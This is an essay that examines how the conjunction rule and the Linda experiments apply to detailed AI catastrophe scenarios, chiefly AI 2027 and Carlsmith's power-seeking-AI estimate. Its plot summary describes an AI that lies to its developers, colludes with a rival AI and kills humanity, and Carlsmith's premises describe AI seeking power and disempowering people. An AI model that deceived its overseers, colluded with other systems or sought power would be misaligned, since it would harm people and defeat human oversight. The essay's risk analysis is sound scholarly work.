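# Logic and psychology in the case for discounting detailed AI catastrophe stories

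## The warning against detailed stories and the two claims inside it

People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe often make their case with a story that names specific steps, actors and dates. Critics often respond by citing the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. It is the error of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. The usual lesson is that each extra detail makes a story less probable but makes it sound more probable.

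Nobody in the debate disputes the first half of that moral, which is a theorem of probability. The second half is a claim about human judgement based on experiments that psychologists have argued over for forty years.

### A detailed story and a reply to it

A prominent recent example of such a story is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote its content. According to the project's *About Us* page, the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style.

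The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can match its best programmers, and by December it has one that is far better than any human at every cognitive task. Early that year China steals one of the company's models, and some months later OpenBrain's researchers discover that a newer system, Agent-4, has been lying to them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

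At that point the story splits. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the American government's trust and strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese rival. The resulting joint system kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with a dozen biological weapons. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to systems that people can monitor. Humanity survives, and a small committee holds most of the power.

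"AI 2027" claims less about what will happen than a hurried reader might think. It states that its goal was predictive accuracy, but also that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". In a note of November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that the authors' median estimates had been somewhat later. They wrote in detail because vague claims about the future are hard to check afterwards, and because working through a whole sequence had made them notice questions they had missed.

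Some of the checking has since happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in April that the story's authors had moved their forecast for general AI to between 2029 and 2032. They later moved it back. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the story's schedule, if an estimate by the evaluation group METR is right. These findings concern the pace of the early chapters. They provide very little evidence about the later steps on which the catastrophe depends, such as the committee vote or the secret bargain.

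Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of ambitious claims about AI, had read part of the story in draft. His reply, *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called it a work of fiction and criticized the race ending. He allowed that things could conceivably go exactly as described, with some very small probability. In a parenthesis, he said the story reminded him a bit of "the old Linda is a bank teller scenario", since people love concrete, vivid scenarios and are poor at estimating probabilities from them.

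The Linda remark is only a parenthesis in the essay. Most of the essay makes other complaints, chiefly that the story lacks a mechanism for how each new system would come about and a serious analysis of alternatives. But the remark recurs in discussions of AI risk, usually just as briefly, and it makes two claims in one sentence.

### Linda

Linda is an invented person. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. Her degree was in philosophy. As a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The two psychologists gave this sketch to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia and asked which of two statements was more probable:

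- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of the students, 85% chose the second. Half of them saw the statements in the opposite order, which made no difference.

The second statement is a conjunction, a claim that two or more things are all true. The general form is "A and B". By the conjunction rule, the probability of "A and B" is never greater than the probability of A:

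P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The same holds for B. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman had written the sketch to fit a feminist and to clash with a bank teller. They concluded that the students had judged probability by resemblance, and called this representativeness.

Two terms for the psychological result are easy to confuse. A person commits the conjunction fallacy by judging "A and B" more probable than A, as most of these students did. A conjunction effect occurs when a group that sees only "A and B" gives higher estimates, on average, than a separate group that sees only A. (Tversky and Kahneman called this a "conjunction error".) Nobody in either group has compared the two claims, so nobody has contradicted himself. Someone who reads a long scenario on the web is usually in the first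 group's position, because nobody has asked him about a less detailed claim.

The Linda problem carries over to AI if we read a detailed story as the claim that all of its steps happen. The race ending of AI 2027 is then a very long conjunction, like "feminist bank teller". A bare claim such as "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" is like "bank teller", because the story would make it true but it could also come true in other ways.

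Tversky and Kahneman already used the result this way in the 1983 paper. They warned that a scenario built from causally linked, representative events may seem more probable than some of those events by themselves, and that using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities could be highly misleading. They still thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination or establish that an outcome is feasible.

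### A theorem, a finding and a piece of advice

When someone says "remember Linda" about a story of AI catastrophe, he may mean any of three things.

He may mean the conjunction rule, which is a mathematical rule and doesn't depend on human psychology. It holds whether or not the steps of the story influence one another, and whether or not anyone finds the story persuasive.

Or he may mean that people who hear a detailed story judge it more probable than they would judge the bare claim. This is a finding about human beings, and it could have turned out otherwise. It can also hold for some people and some ways of asking but not others. The size of the error can vary too, and an error that doubles an estimate matters less than one that multiplies it by fifty.

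Often, though, the person giving the warning wants the listener to lower whatever probability the story suggested. This advice presupposes that the listener's estimate is known to be too high. To lower it by a definite amount, someone must also know roughly how much too high it is.

### Seven warnings

Most of the warnings in circulation go back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He may seem an odd source, since he is among the best-known people warning of catastrophe from AI. The main text is his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, published in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. A draft from August 2006 contains the same warnings, and he added to them in a 2007 essay, *Burdensome Details*, on the site Read the Sequences. His examples mostly concern nanotechnology and the Cold War. The fourth warning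 on this list comes from Marcus.

1. Each added detail can only lower a story's probability. Yudkowsky put this as a requirement of probability theory and applied it to any hypothesis at all.

2. Detail makes a story seem likelier. In *Burdensome Details* he suggested how: a plausible claim makes up for an implausible one in the same package, so that the two average out in the reader's mind. He had futurists particularly in view. A companion post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, asks readers to think of a favourite futurist and count the details.

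3. Readers should therefore mark down the estimate that a story gave them. *Burdensome Details* has a number for this. Forecasters who meet the word "and" in a prediction should cut its probability by "a factor of four, at least", a figure that Yudkowsky took from an experiment on professional forecasters. He also wanted readers to take the details one at a time and ask how anyone could know each of them. If a story has China breaking an arms-control agreement, why China?

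4. A long chain of steps makes a story nearly impossible. Marcus supposed that the race ending needed eight separate conditions, gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent (so that learning that one had come true would not change the chance of another) and multiplied. The chance of that ending within a decade was, he concluded, "indistinguishable from zero".

5. People overrate "all of these happen" and underrate "at least one of these happens". A claim of the second kind is a disjunction, or "A or B". Yudkowsky gave the example of seven events that each have a 90% chance: people overestimate the chance that all seven occur. With seven events at 10% each, they underestimate the chance that at least one occurs. If the events are independent, the right answers are about 48% and 52%. He regarded human extinction within a century as a disjunction, because any of several disasters could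 bring it about, and remarked that disjunctions make for awkward prophecy.

6. Detailed reassurances mislead in the same way as detailed alarms. Somebody says that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of the five could be fatal. Yudkowsky imagined an expert who dismisses nanotechnological war on the grounds that a UN commission will develop the technology first, keep it from spreading until a perfect defence exists, and go on succeeding at this indefinitely.

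7. Vivid scenarios draw money away from broad protection. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological attack by China, Yudkowsky thought, than for a defence that works against such an attack from anyone. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. He also described a 1993 experiment by Johnson and colleagues on business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism insurance on the flight home. Another group would pay only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip.

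Marcus used the fourth warning to argue that a particular catastrophe would not happen, while Yudkowsky used the fifth and sixth to argue that people feel safer than they should. Someone who accepts all seven would have to assign a lower probability both to AI 2027 and to a confident, many-step account of why AI will turn out fine.

### A test for each warning

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the conjunction fallacy had survived every experimental test meant to disprove it. A reader who accepts that has little reason to ask which warnings depend on the theorem and which on the experiments, since both are secure. A reader who suspects that the experiments partly measured how students understood an odd question has strong reason to ask, because that doubt weakens only the warnings that depend on the experiments.

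To test each warning, we can ask whether it would still hold if nobody ever committed the conjunction fallacy. Readers would then never give a detailed story a higher probability than the bare claim, however they were asked. The conjunction effect would also be absent, so a group that saw only the story would give no higher estimates than a group that saw only the bare claim.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that an attorney who guesses at a motive nobody has established may strengthen his case by making it more coherent, although the guess can only lower the probability that his account is true. The claim about probability also holds in the imagined world, but the guess would not strengthen the case there if strengthening it means making jurors find the fuller account more probable than the plainer one.

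The test removes only one error. A reader in the imagined world could still give the race ending of AI 2027 a probability of 9% and the bare claim 10%. That reader would obey the conjunction rule but might still be far too confident in the story. A warning that fails the test can still be true, but it is only as strong as the experiments behind it. A warning that passes may need support of another kind. For example, the multiplication in the fourth warning needs some reason to think that the eight conditions are independent and that 5% is a fair figure for each.

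## What the conjunction rule proves about a story

The conjunction rule follows from two basic assumptions of probability theory. No probability is negative, and when two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Take any claim A and any further detail B. If A comes true, B is either true or false. So A can come true in exactly two ways, "A and B" or "A and not B", and these exclude each other. Therefore:

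P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). Since P(A and not B) can't be negative, P(A and B) is at most P(A). The two are equal only when P(A and not B) is zero.

The proof works whatever A and B are about. Tversky and Kahneman derived the conjunction rule from the broader extension rule: if a second claim is true in every case where the first is true, the first cannot be more probable than the second. This applies even when neither claim contains the word "and". "AI causes a catastrophe by 2030" cannot be more probable than "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040", just as seven-letter words ending in "ing" cannot outnumber seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter.

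### Counting futures and pricing details

In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and 100 of them contain a catastrophe caused by AI before 2040. We then add details of the kind found in the race ending of AI 2027, one at a time, and count the futures that still fit after each one.

| Claim so far | Futures that fit | Share of the previous row | Cost in bits |
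|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2040 | 100 | 0.10 (of 1,000) | 3.32 |
| ... after deceiving its developers | 90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| ... with biological weapons | 60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| ... in the middle of 2030 | 3 | 0.05 | 4.32 |

The count never rises from one row to the next, because each row selects from the futures in the row above. The third column gives conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(B given A). Of the 100 futures with a catastrophe, 90 also have the deception, so the probability of deception given catastrophe is 0.9. Multiplying down the column gives the probability of the whole story, 0.003. This is the chain rule, which for three claims reads:

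P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The last column gives −log₂ of each detail's conditional probability, in bits, so that we can add bits instead of multiplying probabilities. A detail that halves the number of remaining futures adds one bit, and one that quarters it adds two. In the table, the three details added to the bare claim total about 5.1 bits, and the date accounts for 4.3 of them.

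Yudkowsky's post *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers to count a futurist's details, which is a cruder measure. A count would treat the deception and the date alike, although the date lowers the story's probability by nearly thirty times as many bits.

How much a detail lowers a story's probability also depends on what the story has already claimed. Suppose that 4 of the 100 catastrophes happen in the middle of 2030. If the date comes first, it lowers the probability by 4.6 bits, and the deception and the weapons together lower it by only 0.4 more. The total is the same in either order. For the same reason, a detail that sounds outlandish by itself may be likely given the earlier parts of the story. A secret bargain between an American and a Chinese AI is hard to believe today, but it might be likely in a future that already contains two such systems, each able to ruin the other. The chain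 rule uses the probability of the bargain in that future, which is the same as today's probability only if the steps are independent.

Some details don't lower a story's probability. If a story already puts the catastrophe in the middle of 2030, adding "before 2035" contributes −log₂ 1 = 0 bits of improbability, because the date already implies it. *Conjunction Fallacy* therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that an event with added detail "necessarily becomes less probable". *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) correctly says that a conjunction's probability "cannot exceed" that of its parts. A long story may consist largely of consequences that nearly follow from a few improbable claims, so its length is a poor guide to its probability.

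Before estimating a story's probability, a reader has to decide which details to count as part of its claim. Nobody in the debate reads the race ending literally, which would give it no chance of coming true, since OpenBrain is an invented company. "A leading American AI company" is a fairer reading than "OpenBrain", and "a committee votes to carry on" is probably fairer than "a committee votes 6–4 to carry on". Each looser reading covers more possible futures, so two people can disagree about the probability of "the story" because they have different claims in mind.

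### Claims that the rule cannot rank

The conjunction rule applies only to nested claims, where every future that fits one also fits the other. The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027 share their opening chapters, so by the rule neither ending can be more probable than that opening. But the rule doesn't rank the two endings, because no future fits both. Any reason to think the slowdown ending is more likely must come from what we know about companies, governments and AI systems.

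A story with twenty details can be more probable than an unrelated story with two. Tversky and Kahneman's longer version of the Linda problem has eight statements, and the conjunction rule settles only two comparisons among them. "Bank teller and active in the feminist movement" can't be more probable than either "bank teller" or "active in the feminist movement". The list also includes "works in a bookstore and takes Yoga classes", a conjunction whose parts don't appear separately there, so a student could rank it above "bank teller" without error.

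This limits how a critic can use the rule in an argument about AI. Suppose someone answers the race ending by saying it is more likely that developers will notice the deception, governments will step in and the systems will stay under control. That answer is itself a conjunction of three claims. The rule implies that the race ending is less likely than "AI causes a catastrophe" and that the reassuring answer is less likely than "AI causes no catastrophe". It doesn't determine which of the two stories is more likely.

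Nesting can also fail without anyone noticing. A person who reads the race ending alongside the bare claim may take the bare claim to mean "AI causes a catastrophe in some other way". The two claims then exclude each other, and he can rank either one as more likely without breaking the conjunction rule.

### An order without a size

Even when a story entails the bare claim, the conjunction rule shows only that the story is no more probable than the claim. The story could have 99% of the claim's probability or a millionth of it. The ratio depends on the conditional probabilities of the added details, which have to come from knowledge of the world. Yudkowsky's advice to cut a prediction's probability by a factor of four for each "and" is a penalty of two bits per detail. The axioms of probability don't support that figure over half a bit or ten bits.

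The rule also doesn't establish which of two inconsistent estimates is wrong. Suppose a reader gives the race ending 20% and "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" 10%. He could satisfy the rule by lowering his estimate for the story to 10% or less, as people who cite the Linda problem usually recommend. He could also satisfy it by raising his estimate for the bare claim to 20% or more, perhaps because he learned from the story about a route to catastrophe that he had overlooked.

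Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this limit, writing that outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine the probabilities of uncertain events but "merely imposes constraints on the relations among them". People who know different things may give the same event different probabilities, so the rule applies to one person's estimates at a time. If one reader gives the race ending a 20% chance and another gives any AI catastrophe a 5% chance, they disagree sharply, but neither has broken the rule.

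The rule also applies only to probabilities based on the same evidence. Of the 1,000 futures, 100 contain an AI catastrophe and 3 of those match the whole story. If news in early 2030 rules out all but 20 futures, leaving the 3 that match the story and 2 with some other AI catastrophe, the story's probability becomes 3 in 20, or 15%. That is higher than the 10% the bare claim had at the start, but the bare claim has also risen, to 5 in 20, or 25%, so it is still more probable than the story. Someone who thinks AI 2027 is more probable today than he thought an AI catastrophe of any kind was in 2024 may simply have learned a lot since then.

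### Whether an experiment could overturn the rule

Defenders of the first warning, that detail can never raise a story's probability, are right to treat it as immune to anything psychologists might find. An experiment on the Linda problem can show that people rank "A and B" as more probable than A. But even if it showed that everyone always does so, it would refute only a theory about how people reason, because every feminist bank teller would still be a bank teller.

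Experiments can help show whether someone has broken the conjunction rule. If a student uses "probable" to mean "plausible", or takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", he isn't comparing the two nested probabilities. We need evidence about him to find out what he meant.

A more serious challenge would attack the axioms. The proof above adds probabilities, and some theories of uncertain belief don't. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of the Linda experiments, raised this possibility in a footnote to *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). He agreed with the philosopher L. J. Cohen that people may legitimately use "probability" for single events in ways that don't follow the addition rule. Cohen had built a non-additive system, which he called Baconian probability.

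The conjunction rule can survive without addition, however. Tversky and Kahneman listed several non-standard theories that keep it, including Cohen's. Possibility theory, also on their list, grades a claim by the most possible of the outcomes that would make it true, rather than by adding outcomes together. The bare claim covers every outcome that the story covers, and others too, so its most possible outcome must be at least as possible as the story's. The rule could fail only in a theory that let a claim lose support when more outcomes counted as making it true.

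So the first of the seven warnings would still hold in a world where nobody commits the conjunction fallacy, because adding details to a story would still lower its probability by the same amount.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Showing that a person's confidence ought to obey a theorem about probabilities requires an argument beyond the theorem's proof. The best-known such argument uses bets.

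Suppose a student thinks it 10% likely that Linda is a bank teller and 15% likely that she is a feminist bank teller. He treats these figures as fair prices for tickets that pay $100 if the statement on them is true, and he will buy or sell at those prices. A bookmaker sells him a "feminist bank teller" ticket for $15 and buys a "bank teller" ticket from him for $10. The student has now paid $5 more than he has received, and there are three possible outcomes.

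| What Linda turns out to be | The student collects | The student pays out | His result, with the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| A feminist bank teller | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | $100 | −$105 |

The student loses in every case. The bookmaker only needs to know that the student's two prices are in the wrong order, and doesn't need to know anything about Linda. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

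People do make a simpler version of this mistake, at least in hypothetical bets. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet on if they could win $10, and 56% chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller", according to Gigerenzer's table comparing versions of the problem. A bet on "feminist bank teller" can win only if a bet on "bank teller" would also win.

The argument has a gap, because the student may never meet anyone who tries to exploit him, and he can always refuse to bet. The philosopher Peter Vranas acknowledged this in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (2000), where he set out the case for the rule in response to Gigerenzer. He replied that if a clever enough opponent could defeat someone, that person's beliefs are less than ideal even if no such opponent exists. He did not claim that the argument was conclusive. Bets on a catastrophe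 raise a further difficulty, because hardly anyone would survive the race ending of AI 2027 to collect.

Vranas pointed to two other lines of argument. One is that if a person's preferences meet some simple conditions, such as preferring X to Z whenever he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, he chooses as if he were maximizing expected benefit, with probabilities that obey the axioms.

The other argument concerns accuracy and does not involve betting. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that if a set of degrees of confidence breaks the axioms, there is always another set that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out. The proof assumes some reasonable conditions on how to measure accuracy.

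For example, suppose one reader gives the bare claim a probability of 0.10 and the detailed story 0.15, while a second reader gives both 0.125. Each reader's score is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and the truth, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better.

- If no catastrophe happens, the first reader scores 0.0325 and the second 0.03125.
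- If the story comes true, the scores are 1.5325 and 1.53125.
- If a catastrophe happens in some other way, they are 0.8325 and 0.78125.

The second reader does better in all three cases. The margins are small, but the first reader knows in advance that he will do worse. The comparison makes sense even if no one survives to score the predictions.

### Events that happen once or not at all

Gigerenzer's main objection was more radical than his footnote about addition. He argued that under frequentism, the view most statisticians hold, the Linda problem has nothing to do with probability theory. Frequentists define a probability as the share of cases in a long series in which something happens, and Linda is one woman, so there is no series. Gigerenzer quoted the mathematician Richard von Mises, who said that the word "probability", applied to a single event, "has no meaning at all for us".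 Von Mises gave the probability that Germany will some day be at war with Liberia as an example of a question outside the theory. Gigerenzer granted that the students' usual answer violates Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, but denied that it violates the frequentist conception.

If the frequentist objection works for Linda, it works at least as well for AI. Hertwig and Gigerenzer, who restated it in 1999, also quoted the philosopher Stephen Stich's worry that the conjunction fallacy distorts people's estimates of nuclear reactor failures. There are many reactors, so a frequentist can count failures per year of operation. There is no comparable series of civilizations that have built advanced AI, and the forecasts in AI 2027 about what China or an American committee will do look much like von Mises's question about Liberia.

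Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, accusing Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", a refusal to apply any standard to judgements about single events. They pointed out that people do respect the rule for some single events, since few would say that someone is more likely to die within a week than within a year. They added that statisticians' reluctance to give probabilities to single events "is not generally shared by the public".

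Gigerenzer replied the same year, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), that it was puzzling to use the public's intuitions to prove that those intuitions are wrong. That objection is fair. He also answered the example of the week and the year. If a patient is on the verge of death, a sensible person might well say that death is more likely within a week than within a year. That person would assume that the question contrasts next week with the rest of the year, because otherwise it would hardly be worth asking. Gigerenzer held that the conjunction rule, applied to a single event, was "not a general norm for sound reasoning".

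The dying patient is a weaker example than it looks. The sensible person takes "within a year" to mean "after next week but within a year". A death next week would not make that claim true, so neither claim includes the other and the rule doesn't apply. The example shows that people may hear a question differently from how the experimenter meant it, which matters for experiments. It doesn't show that a death within the week could be more probable than a death within a year that includes the week.

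Vranas tried to clear up the rest of the dispute by separating the mathematics from its interpretations. Mathematically, a probability is any assignment of numbers to sets that meets certain conditions. If we treat a claim about a single event as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, a person's degrees of confidence in such claims can then meet those conditions. A frequentist may refuse to call them probabilities, and Vranas was willing to let psychologists ask "How confident are you?" instead of "How probable is it?". Even without numbers, he argued, it is still unreasonable to be highly confident both that something will happen and that it won't.

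The two sides were also closer than they had seemed. Gigerenzer told Vranas that he was not claiming that frequentism is true. In *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (2001), he rejected both the frequentist and the agnostic label as nonsense. He maintained that a rule becomes a standard for good reasoning only when someone has justified it for the kind of situation at hand.

One of Gigerenzer's reasons was that a statement about a single event leaves open which group of cases it refers to. He told of a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

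The same doubt applies to a figure like "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe", because it isn't clear what the 10% is a share of. One forecaster may picture many planets at our stage of development, and another may picture our own history running many times from today. Their numbers need not match, and it isn't obvious how to decide who is right. The conjunction rule holds in either case, provided that each forecaster uses the same group for the detailed story and for catastrophe in general. Every planet or rerun of history in which the whole story happens is also one in which a catastrophe happens.

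The justification that Gigerenzer asked for therefore exists in this case, and it doesn't require a series of similar events or a numerical probability. In every future where the story comes true, the bare claim does too, though a catastrophe could also happen without the story. Someone who is more confident in the story than in the bare claim therefore cannot describe any course of events that would prove them right.

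Someone who takes the frequentist view of one-off events must give up the 1,000 futures, the penalties in bits, Marcus's eight conditions at 5% each, and Yudkowsky's factor of four for predictions about events like this one. The objection weakens the numbers that critics attach to catastrophe stories far more than it weakens the bare ordering.

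## Multiplying the steps of a story

Marcus put the probability of AI 2027's "race" ending at about 4 in 100 billion. The conjunction rule doesn't give a figure by itself, and this one is so small almost entirely because of assumptions that aren't part of the rule.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

Marcus described the story as a pile of long shots. Among them were AI agents reliable enough to advance research, an invention that lets AI systems think in something richer than text, some very specific political choices, and machines that choose to enslave us. A serious analysis, he complained, would have given each one a probability. To show where that leads, he imagined eight conditions, which he didn't list, and compared them to lottery tickets that must all win. At 5% each, the calculation is:

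0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

This is one chance in 25.6 billion. Marcus thought an asteroid was far more likely to hit him.

He acknowledged that the calculation was rough. He treated the conditions as independent "for simplicity", and he called 5% generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous". But assuming independence affects the result far more than choosing 5%. Doubling every probability to 10% multiplies the result by 256, while dropping independence can multiply it by more than a billion.

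If we know only that each of the eight conditions has a 5% chance, the chance that all eight happen could be anything from 0 to 5%. By the conjunction rule, it can't be higher than 5%. It would be 5% if the conditions always occurred together, perhaps because one breakthrough brought about the other seven. It would be zero if two of the conditions never occurred together. Marcus's answer is almost at the bottom of this range.

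The lower limit isn't always zero. Take Yudkowsky's seven events with a 90% chance each. Each one fails in 10% of futures, so even if no two failures overlap, at most 70% of futures contain a failure. All seven events must then happen in at least 30% of futures. In general, for n conditions:

P(all n happen) ≥ (sum of their probabilities) − (n − 1)

When the right-hand side is negative, as it is for Marcus's tickets, the lower limit is zero. For the seven likely events, the range is 30% to 90%, and the familiar answer of 48% is correct only if the events are independent.

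### How much the steps depend on one another

The chain rule allows for dependence. The table keeps Marcus's 5% for the first step and varies the rest.

| Chance of each later step, given the earlier ones | Chance that all eight happen |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 25.6 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 50% | 1 in 2,560 |
| 80% | 1 in 95, or about 1% |
| 95% | 1 in 29, or about 3.5% |
| 100% | 1 in 20, or 5% |

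The 80% row is consistent with Marcus's figure for any single ticket, since each of the eight conditions could have a 5% chance by itself.

The steps can also be correlated without causing one another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI progress turns out to be extremely fast. If it does, each of the eight conditions has a 70% chance, and if it doesn't, each has about a 1.6% chance. Suppose also that the conditions are independent given the speed of progress. Each condition has an overall chance of 5%, but the chance that all eight happen is about 0.3%, more than 70 million times Marcus's figure.

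By Marcus's own account, the steps of the story depend on one another. He wrote that everything in it rests on the arrival, by the end of 2025, of AI agents that are great at research. If a later step can't happen without those agents, and the agents and the later step each have an overall chance of 5%, the later step must be certain once the agents exist.

He could reply that he meant 5% as the chance of each step given the earlier ones. The multiplication would then be sound even if the steps aren't independent. But he would have to defend 5% for every step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. That would be hard for the secret bargain, for example, once both AI systems exist.

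Dependence between steps can also make a story less likely. When OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 lying, the committee gains a new reason to shut it down. A critic who expects officials to react sensibly could give the 6–4 vote to continue a lower probability after the discovery than before it.

The result also depends on how many steps are long shots. *AI 2027* contains dozens of events, but *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a reader's scene-by-scene review, found that most scenes were realistic extrapolations of the scene before. The exceptions were three or four places where the story inserts science-fiction technology, such as an AI's invention of a language far better than any human one. If only those places are long shots, their combined probability is between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 160,000, even assuming that they are independent and have a 5% chance each. The reviewer still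 thought several of the plausible scenes came decades too early.

The dates are another problem for the calculation. Marcus argued that the steps were unlikely to happen on the story's schedule, and that one late step would delay the whole timeline. But his conclusion covered the next decade, and a story that runs three years late could still end within that decade. The chance that every step happens on time therefore understates the chance of the ending he was dismissing.

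### Carlsmith's six premises

Four years before AI 2027, Joseph Carlsmith multiplied probabilities much more carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can't control. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

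| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
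| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product of his six premises' probabilities to 5%. The premises name no company, country or weapon, so they are much less specific than the steps of AI 2027. The race ending would make roughly all six true, so by the conjunction rule anyone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% has to give the race ending a probability of 5% or less. His figure and Marcus's differ by a factor of about a billion, but they don't conflict, because they are answers to different questions.

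Some evidence suggests that Carlsmith estimated each premise in light of the others. In an appendix, he shortened the argument to three premises, leaving out the one about incentives, and lowered his figure for the premise about difficulty from 40% to 35%. He reasoned that without strong incentives, dangerous systems were less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

He also considered how early steps could make later ones less likely. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and an accident on that scale might lead governments to ban the systems responsible. High-profile nuclear accidents had helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, but decades of warnings about climate change had not solved that problem. This uncertainty is one reason he gave his fifth premise only a 40% probability, even assuming the first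 four are true.

Carlsmith repeatedly pointed out that the result is fragile. With low and high estimates for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Even these six broad premises felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

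In a May 2022 note he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities would produce this seemingly large increase. Raising the first five from 65 to 75%, 80 to 92%, 40 to 46%, 65 to 75% and 40 to 46% doubles the product.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky also warned against carelessly multiplying the probabilities of steps, an error he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by breaking an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying these to conclude that the event is very unlikely.

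The method can go wrong because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Suppose an event needs ten steps and each has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, so the event has a 60% chance. A forecaster who avoids going above 80% for any step will give the event at most an 11% chance, although no single estimate looks unreasonable. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of slight underestimates can be convincing even when the product is far too low, because people find middling probabilities sensible.

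Splitting a step in two doesn't change a story's overall probability if the estimates are right. A step with a 64% chance can become two steps with an 80% chance each, and their product is still 64%. But if a forecaster slightly underestimates every step, each split lowers the overall estimate further, so the result depends on how many steps the forecaster splits the story into.

A forecaster may also fail to imagine the world in which the earlier steps have happened. When he estimates the probability of the sixth step, he should picture a future in which five surprising things have already happened and consider what he would have learned from them. If he still pictures today's world, his estimates will often be too low, even if he labels them as conditional.

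The remaining error is to treat a step as necessary when the event could happen without it. This objection has little force against Marcus, who was estimating the chance of a particular story. It matters more for Carlsmith, who was estimating the chance of any catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He accepted the point and called his estimate a lower bound, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

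Carlsmith had discussed all of these worries and tried to reduce them. His three-premise version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. If the number of premises had lowered the estimate, halving their number should have raised it. But he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, so the shorter version was a weak check.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the steps gives answers that are systematically too low, even when people use conditional probabilities. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct. If the claim is right, forecasters should adjust such products upwards. Carlsmith replied to worries of this kind that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some events do require many conditions to be met, and a forecaster who gives a single probability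 for the whole event may overlook how many there are.

The opposite argument has a matching weakness. Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it and slightly overrate each one. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give the event about a 10% chance, but rating each route at 5% raises that to about 40%.

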